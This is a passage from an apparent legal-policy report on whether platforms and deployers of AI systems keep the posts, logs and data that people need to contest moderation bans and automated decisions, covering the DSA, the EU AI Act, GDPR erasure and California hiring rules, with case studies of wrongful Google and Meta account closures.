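Under Article 17, Facebook has to send her a statement of reasons by the day it removes the post. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule she allegedly broke, whether software found the post or decided to remove it, and how she can challenge the removal. It must be specific enough for her to use those remedies, but Facebook does not have to include a copy of the post. "Your post about poppy seeds broke our rules on drugs" would probably be specific enough. A person whose account is closed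 with only the message that it "broke our rules" has much less information to use in an appeal.

Under Article 20, the gardener can complain to Facebook free of charge for at least six months after it informs her of the removal, which means until at least 1 September. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and Facebook may not decide her complaint by automated means alone. Article 20 goes further than the GDPR's Article 22 because it covers the removal of a single post, however slight the effect on her. If her complaint shows that the removal was wrong, Facebook must reverse it without undue delay.

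The complaint system must also make it easy to submit a well-substantiated complaint. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. If that is right, the gardener might be unable to submit a screenshot of her post even if she had one.

Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent settlement body that a national regulator has certified. She pays little or nothing, and if she wins, Facebook pays the body's fees. Both sides have to engage in good faith, but the result does not bind them. She can also go to court.

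Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission, after removing any personal data. A researcher can use the database to count the posts that software removed under a particular rule, but the gardener can't use it to prove what her caption said.

None of these four provisions expressly obliges Facebook to keep the post. The best argument for such a duty is that Article 20 requires an effective complaint system, and nobody can reconsider or restore a post that no longer exists. This argument seems convincing for the six months in which she may complain. It also gives Facebook a good defence against claims that data protection law required earlier deletion, because Facebook needs the post to meet a legal duty. But a company that deletes posts sooner can fairly argue that the DSA sets no retention period, and a user would probably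 have to sue to find out whether the implied duty exists.

### Terrorist content: a duty to keep what the platform removes

*Regulation (EU) 2021/784 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), usually called the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, lets national authorities order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour. Under Article 6, the company must then preserve the material for six months, along with related data that it removed at the same time. It may use the copy only for complaints and court proceedings about the removal, or to prevent or prosecute terrorist offences. A court or authority can order longer storage while proceedings continue.

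If an authority orders the removal of a journalist's video of an attack, she can challenge the order in a national court under Article 9, as IRIS Merlin's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force* explains. She may have a good case, because the regulation does not treat journalistic material as terrorist content. The preserved copy of the video would show that her commentary condemned the attack, but the video's address and any screenshot in the order would not.

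Tech Against Terrorism's *European Regulation on Terrorist Content Online (TCO)* summarises the duty as covering only content that a company removes after an order or under a "specific measure", meaning a precaution that companies exposed to terrorist content have to take. Article 6 does not apply if Facebook removes the same video under its own rules, with neither an order nor a specific measure. The journalist's evidence may therefore be safer if a government orders the removal than if Facebook chooses to remove the video.

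Nobody can yet say how much the preserved copies help. By the end of 2023 the Commission knew of at least 349 removal orders from six countries and no challenges to any of them, according to its report on EU Monitor. The lack of challenges may have had little to do with preservation. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, has described practical obstacles to using the remedies and people's limited incentives to try. Someone whose video the police may be examining has a reason not to draw attention to it.

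### Do platforms keep posts for as long as users can appeal?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has no fixed retention period for most data. According to the extract from its privacy policy on ConductAtlas, it decides "on a case-by-case basis" and considers, among other things, whether it needs the data to investigate violations or protect its own rights. In its 2018 data policy, Facebook said it kept information from accounts it had disabled for at least a year to prevent repeat abuse. Meta's current page on account closures, *Disabling accounts* (2025), gives no period for keeping the contents.

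The periods that are easiest to find concern people who delete their own accounts. Security Magazine compared several of them. If the companies applied the same periods to posts they removed, a post removed on 1 March would disappear before the right to complain expired on 1 September:

| Service | Retention after a user deletes her account | Date the post would disappear | Days left to complain without it |
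|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 180 days | 28 August | 4 |
| Reddit, Twitch | 90 days | 30 May | 94 |
| Snapchat | 60 days | 30 April | 124 |
| TikTok, X | 30 days | 31 March | 154 |

In practice, users are probably better off than this, since companies have their own reasons to keep material that broke their rules. TikTok, for instance, supplied a Romanian user's post to a settlement body in May 2025, more than a month after he had disputed his suspension. But users can't rely on retention periods that companies don't publish.

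Even a full six months would be too short for some closed accounts. Meta gives accounts strikes for many kinds of violation, and each strike counts for a year. Suppose Facebook wrongly removes the gardener's poppy post in March and she doesn't complain. The following January, it closes her account because of five strikes, including that one. She can complain about the closure, but her time to complain about the post ended in September. To let her show that the strike was wrong, Facebook would have to keep the post for the year the strike counts, plus the six months she has to complain about a closure based on it. That makes 18 months, three times the period for terrorist content.

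Appealing early can also shorten the time a user has to collect evidence. Fox News reports that Facebook users usually have 180 days to appeal a suspension, but once Facebook denies an appeal, the closure becomes permanent and they cannot ask for another review. One Instagram user received her denial within minutes, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. A user who appeals before saving any evidence may therefore be worse off than one who first spends a day collecting it.

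### What the settlement bodies get to see

The best figures on outside appeals come from Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body in Dublin that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It could handle about 12,400 of them and made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average.

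The platform did not supply the content in 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%. When this happens, the centre normally makes a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging the post, as it was already doing by the time of Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025). It reviewed the content in the remaining cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

The chance of a real review depended heavily on what the platform had done:

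| Dispute | Number | Reviewed with the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a reported post online | More than 3,200 decisions | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 1,800 decisions | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 disputes | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Reviewers saw about two-thirds of the posts that were still online, a third of the removed posts, and at most 3% of the content from suspended accounts. Part of the reason is that the centre can open the link itself if a post is still online. People who lose their whole account have the most at stake but are the least likely to get a decision on the facts.

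The Appeals Centre Europe report does not say how many of these cases failed because the platform had deleted the content, and no published count seems to exist. Some platforms said they could not find the content, although the user had supplied all the details that the centre and the platforms had agreed were necessary. Others sent the text of the user's profile, or argued wrongly that the dispute fell outside the DSA. These figures do not distinguish deletion from poor search tools or unwillingness. For Meta, unwillingness or poor organisation seems more likely than routine deletion. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended accounts, and many of these disputes must have concerned recent decisions, since the centre accepts only decisions from the previous 180 days.

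The 35% reversal rate for accounts deserves little weight. Platforms choose which cases to supply, and they may find the offending post faster when it is plainly offensive, which would make the rate too low. But people who complain may have better cases than those who don't, which would make it too high.

A default decision has limited value because it doesn't bind the platform or determine whether the user broke a rule. The centre asks for only the last post that led to a suspension. That makes sense when one post caused the closure, but it would not reveal the gardener's mistaken strike from the previous March.

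Fewer appeals succeed inside the companies, at least when people report illegal content and the platform leaves it up. According to Arimont's (2026) parliamentary question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the campaign group HateAid found that 24% of such internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. These are HateAid's own test cases, and the posts were still online, so missing evidence can't explain the fall.

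### A restriction that X did not announce

A platform can also leave a post in place and show it to fewer people. In October 2023 X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher who had posted about the EU's plans for detecting child abuse material, so other users could no longer find him normally through search. X's software had apparently linked his post to child abuse material. Mekić sued without the support of a large organisation, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam district court ruled in his favour in two linked cases.

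In one case, the court found that X had breached the DSA, partly because its explanation was too vague to satisfy Article 17. In the other, it held that the restriction was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court rejected X's argument that the effect on the user was not significant enough, because he used the account for his work. It ordered X to give him meaningful information about how it had reached the decision.

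Mekić had an advantage over a user whose post X had deleted, because his post was still up and the judge could read it. But he lacked proof that X had restricted his account. To the user, a hidden restriction looks like an ordinary drop in engagement. The obvious way to prove one is to ask friends to search for the account and save the results, which they must do while the restriction lasts. Afterwards, only the company's log can show when it started and ended and which post triggered it.

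### The father whose account Google closed

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone copied the photos to Google's servers, Google's software flagged them as possible child abuse, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, more than ten years of photos and, because Google was also his mobile provider, his phone number. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *The New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

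Mark explained the infection in an appeal, and Google refused it within days. The police had meanwhile obtained the contents of his account with a search warrant. Their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He appealed again with the police report, but Google refused again, and in 2022 it told him it would permanently delete the account.

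The doctor's file, the prescription and the police report gave Mark unusually good evidence about the photographs. But Google told Hill that its staff had also found a video, about six months older, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and couldn't watch it because it was in the closed account. He thought it probably showed a private family moment, in which case the video would have been his best evidence.

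Mark was trying to get a copy of his account's contents from the police, who still had them on a thumb drive because he had been suspected of a crime. The drive held the fullest record of his innocence.

Better records would probably not have saved the account, though. Google had the photos and the police report when it refused the second time, and it told Hill that it stood by its decision. Users who contest a decision also need someone who must look at the evidence again.

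A father in the EU would be only slightly better protected today. Google would have to give him a statement of reasons, since Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers any service that stores material for its users. The complaint system in Article 20 and the settlement bodies in Article 21 apply only to online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, so they wouldn't cover a private photo library. He could invoke the GDPR, but Google would argue that the decision was not solely automated because its staff had looked at the photos.

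### The Meta bans

In 2025, large numbers of Facebook and Instagram users began to complain that Meta had closed their accounts by mistake, often over alleged child sexual exploitation. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ asked Meta about 18 such accounts. Meta restored half of them within hours and 15 by the time of RNZ's report in September 2025. It had suspended some of the 15 as early as March and refused to restore them on appeal.

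These cases can't establish an error rate, because the journalists presumably chose the more convincing ones. But they show that Meta still held the accounts about six months after closing them, so the appeals had not failed for lack of data. By Meta's figures, users appealed 9.91% of its removals for child exploitation in the latest quarter, up from 4.38% a year earlier.

Meta sometimes banned accounts again after restoring them. In one case from August 2025, which Slashdot quotes from the BBC, a human moderator had apparently confirmed a man's ban in June. Instagram apologised and restored his account at the end of July. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too. A user who wins an appeal therefore has reason to save the apology. If the company keeps the data that made the account look suspicious but not the finding that the suspicion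 was wrong, the software can make the same mistake again, much as Dutch officials went on suspecting people whom colleagues had already cleared.

In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson and her husband for deletion over fraud and deception. The couple run a business from Portugal teaching English on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "All your information will be permanently deleted." It added that she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*.

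Meta never told Hanson, who had nearly a million followers, which post had broken the rules, Notebookcheck reports. She presumably had hundreds of lessons online, so even with a copy of every one she would not have known which to defend. Because she works from Portugal, the DSA covers her. A notice that doesn't identify the post seems unlikely to meet Article 17, and it seems unfair for Meta to present its refusal as final when Article 21 lets her appeal to an outside body. Meta maintains that humans make these decisions, but she would need its review log to check that.

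Athenia Rodney's case depended on a different record, her login history. She runs the organisation JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer regulator) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until *The New York Times* stepped in. The documents proved her identity but couldn't show who had posted the material. To show that, she needed the times, devices and locations in the login history, which Meta deletes when it deletes all of an account's data.

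Other bans rest on evidence that no user could have kept. Meta says on its website that it may disable an account because the owner liked or saved violating content, or belonged to a group that Meta has removed. A former member of a removed group then can't show that it was, for example, a harmless group about children's swimming lessons when she joined.

Users in several countries also report that they couldn't retrieve their data. In *Banned from Instagram with no right of appeal*, Tims describes a British designer and event organiser whom Instagram banned for violence and incitement six days after he had sold 1,500 tickets for a concert. Tims found nothing violent in the designer's work except some toy weapons. Meta held his only list of contacts and did not let him retrieve it. In *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, Karadeglija (2026) reports that Jasmine Ault, in Toronto,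 lost an account with 20 years of memories and could reach only chatbots. Other users, such as the Instagram user described by AARP, got a "Download Your Information" button as part of the appeal.

None of these reports mentions restriction of processing. A European who receives a notice like Hanson's can request it in the same message as a copy of her data. Meta may dispute the request, but once it has her message, it can hardly claim later that it deleted the account without knowing she wanted it as evidence.

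Meta rejects the general criticism. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts told *The New York Times* that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had made the five bans the newspaper asked about. This may well be true, but if human staff wrongly closed 1,000 accounts, the new tools would still wrongly close about 870 in the same number of decisions, and the account holders would need a way to prove the mistake. The 13% figure also depends on how Meta identifies mistakes. If it relies on successful appeals, it would count a wrongful ban as correct when the user had no effective way to appeal.

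### The Oversight Board and closed accounts

For a long time, the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, could not help users whose accounts had been closed, because its charter lets users appeal decisions about posts but not about whole accounts. Its first decision on a closed account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), came out on 4 June, after Meta itself referred the case. Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers because two posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and the board agreed with Meta.

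More than 750 people sent comments that met the board's terms. Most wrote about the closure of their own accounts rather than the threats. They said that they didn't know why Meta had closed the accounts, that they couldn't appeal or that they couldn't download their content. Some had received a refusal within moments.

The board answered with general principles for platforms. It wants users to have a dashboard showing past violations, penalties and pending appeals, which they can download and still access after a ban. It also says that users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and that companies should not decide appeals by running the same data through the same automated process. Platforms should prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially when a single violation closes an account.

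These proposals would have helped Hanson, because a list of violations would have identified the post. They would have done less for Mark, who knew what Google accused him of and needed to see the video. The Oversight Board does not ask companies to keep removed posts or give users a copy. It also made no formal recommendations, because this was a pilot case.

Meta closed the account in 2025. In its referral, it gave the board five posts from the year before the closure, along with the account's record of strikes and ten earlier restrictions. Meta can evidently find old posts when it wants a review, but it gave the Appeals Centre content in about one in 50 suspension disputes.

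On 2 December 2026 the board announced a second such case. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta closed an Instagram account over its name, which contained a racial slur, and its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The account had no other posts, and its owner did not appeal. Keeping the evidence is easy in such a case because the dispute concerns only one picture and a few words. The profile information, which the Appeals Centre usually finds of little use, would be almost everything a reviewer needed.

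### When the kept copy does harm

Copies of removed images that would help a wrongly banned user appeal can hurt the people shown in them. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, about two-thirds of 150 survivors of recorded child abuse said that the circulation of the images affected them differently from the abuse itself, because the circulation never ends. American law requires companies to report child abuse material and preserve it for investigators, and in 2024 Congress extended the preservation period from 90 days to a year.

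Keeping harmful material for a good purpose can itself cause harm. *Forbes* reported in August 2022 that people who had moderated TikTok videos for a contractor had been trained with a document containing images of abused children, and that many employees could open it. TikTok said that its training materials had strict access controls and contained no such images. If the moderators were right, more people saw the images because a company had kept them to improve its decisions.

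A company can sometimes delete a picture and still let the user appeal by storing a hash, a short code computed from the file that identifies it but doesn't show what it depicts. If Google had kept only the hashes of Mark's medical photos, he or his doctor could have sent in the originals, Google could have confirmed that they were the flagged files, and a reviewer could have looked at them alongside the prescription. The hash would have to tolerate small changes, since apps often compress pictures. Hashes would not have worked for the video, which Mark no longer had. For material like that, the company would need sealed storage or something similar.

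How much a deletion hurts a user's appeal depends on what the parties disagree about. Suppose a man posts a nude picture of his former girlfriend, Instagram removes it, and he appeals, saying she agreed to the post. The picture can't show whether she agreed, so Instagram could delete it and judge his appeal just as well from a short description and the messages he relies on. She might want a copy preserved for the police, and that should be her choice because she bears the risk if it leaks. In the gardener's appeal, by contrast, the only evidence of whether she offered drugs is a photo of poppies and a three-word caption, and nobody would be harmed if Facebook kept both for 18 months.

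## The EU AI Act: logs kept for at least six months

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), or AI Act, requires the logs of AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits to be kept for at least six months. A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. The logs are meant to let companies and regulators monitor the systems, and the six-month period isn't tied to how long people have to challenge a decision. By contrast, EU law makes companies preserve some terrorist content for six months after they remove it, partly so that people can challenge the removal.

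### What high-risk systems must record

The duty to keep logs covers high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duty falls on both the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks CVs, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

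Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, let the provider track its performance after the sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Helping a person contest a decision is not one of these purposes.

The Act has a minimum list of contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an online edition of the provision, the log must contain:

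- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

This would help a man whom police stopped because the software mistook him for someone else. He could compare the image with his own face and find out who had confirmed the match. The Act has no similar list for hiring, which would include the applicant's data and the name of the recruiter who confirmed the rejection.

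Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers in almost the same words (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Each company must keep only the logs it controls, for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, so the loan applicant's chances of contesting the decision would depend on whether her online lender is one of these institutions.

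Article 18 also requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. This documentation describes the system in general, including how its components feed into each other. In 2037, an inspector could still read how a hiring system launched in 2028 was designed to rank applicants. To find out how it ranked a particular applicant, the inspector would need a log kept about nine years longer than the minimum.

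### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

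The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR continues to govern explanations of fully automated decisions. For this reason AlgoSoc, in an academic opinion piece, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect. This underrates its effect on decisions in which a person takes part. The Amsterdam court refused to make Uber explain the logic of its software to one driver because the decision about him was not fully automated. Article 86 would probably cover such a driver, since the Act classifies software for managing and dismissing workers as high-risk.

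It is less certain how much an applicant would learn from the explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social ministry, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. But the Act's wording does not clearly require an account of how the software reached its output. A recruiter could arguably comply by writing that the software ranked an applicant 140th out of 200 and that he interviewed the top 20. If the software had misread the dates on her CV, she would still not know.

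Article 86 also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, and it doesn't require the deployer to keep any records for answering a request. An applicant who asks 200 days after the decision is entitled to an explanation that the employer may no longer be able to give.

### A later start, and an exemption for older systems

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A month before that date, the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

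The regulation did not postpone Article 86. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, but the AI Act requires nobody to keep the logs that could support one. Companies could dispute even that right by arguing that no system is high-risk yet, because the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* also postpones the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 probably applies anyway, since it refers directly to the list in Annex III, but no court has settled this.

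The exemption for older systems could matter for much longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system launched before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The launch date is that of the first copy. If a company first sold a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design, neither the company nor an employer who buys the tool in 2029 has to keep its logs. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86. Providers often retrain their models, and the Act does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

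### Is six months a minimum or a maximum?

Under both retention rules, the six months apply "unless provided otherwise in applicable Union or national law", in particular "Union law on the protection of personal data". Article 2(7) also leaves the GDPR almost entirely unaffected. An employer might therefore argue that the GDPR's storage limitation principle allows it to delete its logs after 30 days.

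This argument is weak. Most logs in hiring or credit contain personal data, so if a general principle were enough to shorten the period, the minimum would have little effect. Complying with the AI Act is also a valid purpose for keeping the data, so the storage limitation principle does not prevent it. The exception makes more sense if it refers to specific rules on deletion, such as the one in Article 26(10). If police use software to search recorded footage for a suspect and the judge or authority refuses permission, the police must delete the personal data linked to that search.

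The employer must keep the log for the first six months, even if the applicant asks it to erase her data. The GDPR allows this through its exception for processing that the law requires.

After six months, the AI Act gives the employer a reason to keep the log only if a longer period is appropriate to the system's purpose. Otherwise the employer has to find another reason or delete the log. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Six months will often work like a maximum, though it is not legally one, because a cautious company will be tempted to enter exactly six months in its schedule rather than justify every additional month.

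An applicant could reply that software used to reject applicants needs logs for as long as those applicants can sue. That seems a sensible reading of "appropriate to the intended purpose", and an employer that wants to keep its logs longer can rely on it. This argument is harder to use against an employer that has already deleted its logs, because Article 12 ties them to monitoring the system, and six months may well be enough for that.

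### Which claims outlive the logs?

Suppose an employer rejects a woman on 10 January 2028 (day 0) because new AI software ranked her too low. The employer may delete the log from about day 183 (11 July). Her deadline for bringing a claim depends on the country and the type of claim. The last row of the table covers a different case, in which a company wrongly refuses a customer a contract. All the dates assume that the claimant knows the relevant facts from the start.

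| Claim | Deadline in Germany | Deadline in France | Does it outlive the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Day 60 for a written claim, then up to day 152 to sue | Day 1,827 (five years) | Only in France |
| Damages for a breach of data protection law | Day 1,451 (end of 2031) | Day 1,827 | In both countries |
| Damages for a breach of duty towards a consumer | Day 1,451 | Day 1,827 | In both countries |

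Germany's equal treatment act gives rejected applicants two months to claim discrimination in writing, and the labour courts' rules give them another three months to sue. The French Labour Code allows five years from the day the discrimination comes to light. The GDPR sets no time limit for claiming damages, so each country's general rules apply. Germany allows three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the claim, and France allows five years. Some special periods are shorter, such as the two years for most disputes over French insurance contracts, but even those are about a year and a half longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

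The only claim in the table with a time limit that fits within six months is also one of the most likely to be discovered late. German courts don't start the two-month limit until the applicant knows about the discrimination. If a newspaper reports in September that the software marked down women over 50, an applicant in that group may still be in time to sue, but the employer may have deleted the log in July.

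Authorities face a similar problem. Under the amended Act, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends. National anti-discrimination bodies can obtain records kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it, but not records the employer has lawfully deleted.

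Evidence about groups can also disappear under the Act's rules on correcting bias. The amended Act lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A woman whom the software rejected before the correction might need those data to prove that it had disadvantaged people like her. The company could preserve much of the evidence by keeping a table of rejection rates by group, without keeping anyone's ethnic origin.

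Longer periods are possible. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes a provision that lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers. France could use it to make employers keep hiring logs for five years, and California already requires four years for hiring data. But employers would then keep data on every rejected applicant for five years, and most of those applicants will never sue. Telling applicants when the log will be deleted and how to have it kept would require storing less data. Deployers must already inform people that they use a high-risk system on them, so they could add this information to the same notice.

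### What the logs may leave out

Even a log that is kept long enough may not contain the evidence needed to contest a decision. An employer could plausibly argue that a line such as "10 January 2028, 14:02, application 4471, score 38, rejected" satisfies Article 12 because it records an event. But the line does not show which data the software read, which threshold applied or whether anyone looked at the result.

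The gap is wider for AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, such as asking a language model what to do, retrieving documents and calling other programs. Mahale asks what a provider would have to record so that someone could later establish which step caused the outcome. The Act doesn't require such a record, and a provider could meet all of Article 12's purposes without being able to identify which step determined a contested decision.

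An obvious remedy, running the agent again with one step changed to see whether the result changes, can mislead. Mahale shows this with an invented agent that handles a loan application in four steps. It chooses a greeting, retrieves a credit record, chooses a page layout and calls a scoring tool. The greeting and the layout can't affect the result. The record is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tool copies it nine times out of ten and otherwise gives the opposite. The result is the average of the record and the tool's output. In the contested run, both were 1, so the result was 1.

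To test a step, an investigator makes the agent repeat it, lets the later steps run again and works out the average change in the result:

| Step | Can it affect the result? | Average change if later steps make new random choices | Average change if later steps reuse the original random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the greeting | No | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieve the credit record | Yes | −0.50 | −0.50 |
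| Choose the layout | No | −0.05 | 0 |
| Call the scoring tool | Yes | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random choices, the greeting looks exactly as important as the credit record, because the agent retrieves the record again after repeating the greeting, and the record now comes out as 0 half the time. If the log has preserved the original random choices, the greeting correctly gets an importance of zero.

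Even then, a record that plainly matters can get a zero. In about one run in ten, the tool contradicts the record. Changing the record then moves the two halves of the result in opposite directions, and the effects cancel out.

It is also unclear which question an investigator should ask. Mahale compared this method with an existing rule that looks for the step at which the outcome became inevitable. In 60 runs of the invented system, the existing rule always identified the tool, while Mahale's method identified the credit record in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, but someone whose file contains another person's debt will care more about the record.

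Mahale derives twelve requirements from this analysis. They include recording the order of the steps, their inputs and outputs, what outside sources returned and when, and the keys from which the system generated its random choices. Storing the keys adds no overhead if the provider plans for it, but nobody can add them later. Ordinary monitoring tools already mostly record the order of the steps. Another requirement is to keep the record as long as the technical documentation, which would mean ten years. Mahale acknowledges that this raises a question under storage limitation and leaves it open.

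These results come from an invented system. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether existing logs identify the steps that caused a decision, but had no live system to run it on. It is therefore unknown how often real logs would mislead an investigator.

For an individual challenge, the list could be much shorter. The loan applicant mainly needs the credit record exactly as the agent retrieved it. With that, she can prove that the debt was not hers and ask a person to decide again. Proving that the debt caused the refusal is harder. If the lender reran its agent without the debt and the agent approved her, the approval might be due to chance. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, at a setting that should remove randomness.

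Several companies may also each hold part of the log. An employer's AI agent might run on a software company's servers, use another company's language model and query a background-check service. Each company has to keep at most the part it controls, so perhaps none of them has the whole log. The applicant is entitled to an explanation only from the employer, which probably knows the least about how the software works.

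### Waiting for a standard

A technical standard could fill some of these gaps. Under Article 40, a system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its *Official Journal*. In June 2025 the Commission renewed its request for such standards. The request's specification for logging is very short. It asks the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12, which leaves the details to them.

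The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a logging standard, prEN 18229-1, and consulted on it until 20 August 2026. Drafts at this stage are not public. The final standard may well specify in detail what a log should contain, but Mahale found no published reference to any standard under the Act.

### When the log keeps what the company erased

Logs can also preserve data that a company says it has erased. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask the lender to delete her file. If an employee deletes it and the system logs the deletion along with her name, address and income, the lender still holds that data.

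In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority reprimanded a controller for storing excessive information about erasure requests in its logs. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) report the case in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, which analyses 205 decisions on erasure from the first five years of the GDPR. A company may need some record to prove that it dealt with a request, but a request number, a date and the outcome would usually be enough. The researchers advise companies to keep erased data out of logs, to log only what is essential and to set an expiry date.

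Ordinary software causes much of the problem. The researchers examined Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine that companies run on their own data. When someone deletes a record, Elasticsearch only marks it as deleted and removes it later. Copies can also remain in back-ups and event logs, with no time limit and no built-in way to remove one person's data. The researchers wrote about 450 lines of code that removed the data from all these places. On a test collection of 36 million posts from a programming forum, the process took about 24 minutes, nearly all of it spent restoring and rebuilding the back-up. Editing the logs took less than a second.

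That speed is good for erasure but worrying for evidence, because a company that can remove a person's data from its logs in a second can remove the record of an embarrassing decision just as easily. A log that nobody can edit is better evidence, but it keeps everything until it expires.

People also can't rely on controllers to tell them what data remains. In 17 of the 205 decisions, the controller had confirmed an erasure that it had not carried out. If a lender tells someone it no longer holds her file, she should therefore ask specifically about logs and back-ups. A forgotten copy that breaks the erasure rules might contain the only proof that the lender used another person's debt in its decision.

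Companies that design logs under the AI Act will have to choose how much of each application to copy into them. If an employer's log contains only a reference number, erasing the application also destroys the evidence an applicant needs to contest the decision, although the log still appears to comply. If the log contains the whole application, the employer will still have an applicant's CV in July when she asked for erasure in January. Copying only the values that the software used, such as her years of experience and the dates it read from the CV, would let her show that it had misread them, and the employer would not have to keep the rest.

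## Hiring software in California: decision data kept for four years

Since 1 October 2025, employers in California have had to keep the data behind automated hiring decisions for at least four years, eight times the EU AI Act's minimum for logs. The state's privacy law also gives job applicants a right to have their data deleted. But if a rejected applicant asks an employer to delete her file, the retention rule requires the employer to keep most of it.

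### What employers must keep

California's Civil Rights Council writes the regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), the state's main law against discrimination at work. According to the Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), the new rules clarify how existing law applies to hiring software. Its *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. This definition covers a ranking of CVs that a recruiter is free to ignore, which would often fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

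Automated-decision data include the system's inputs and outputs, such as an applicant's answers, her score and the outcome. They also include data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. If a retailer has its software tuned on the CVs of its 400 best salespeople, it must keep those CVs too. The definition doesn't cover the vendor's general training data or mention the model. Two years after a decision, an expert could see what the software read and how it scored the applicant, but might be unable to run the same version again.

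The duty to keep decision data for four years applies to employers with five or more staff, employment agencies and unions. Anyone who recruits or screens applicants on an employer's behalf, including through software, is the employer's agent and also counts as an employer. A company that only sells a program does not count as an employer.

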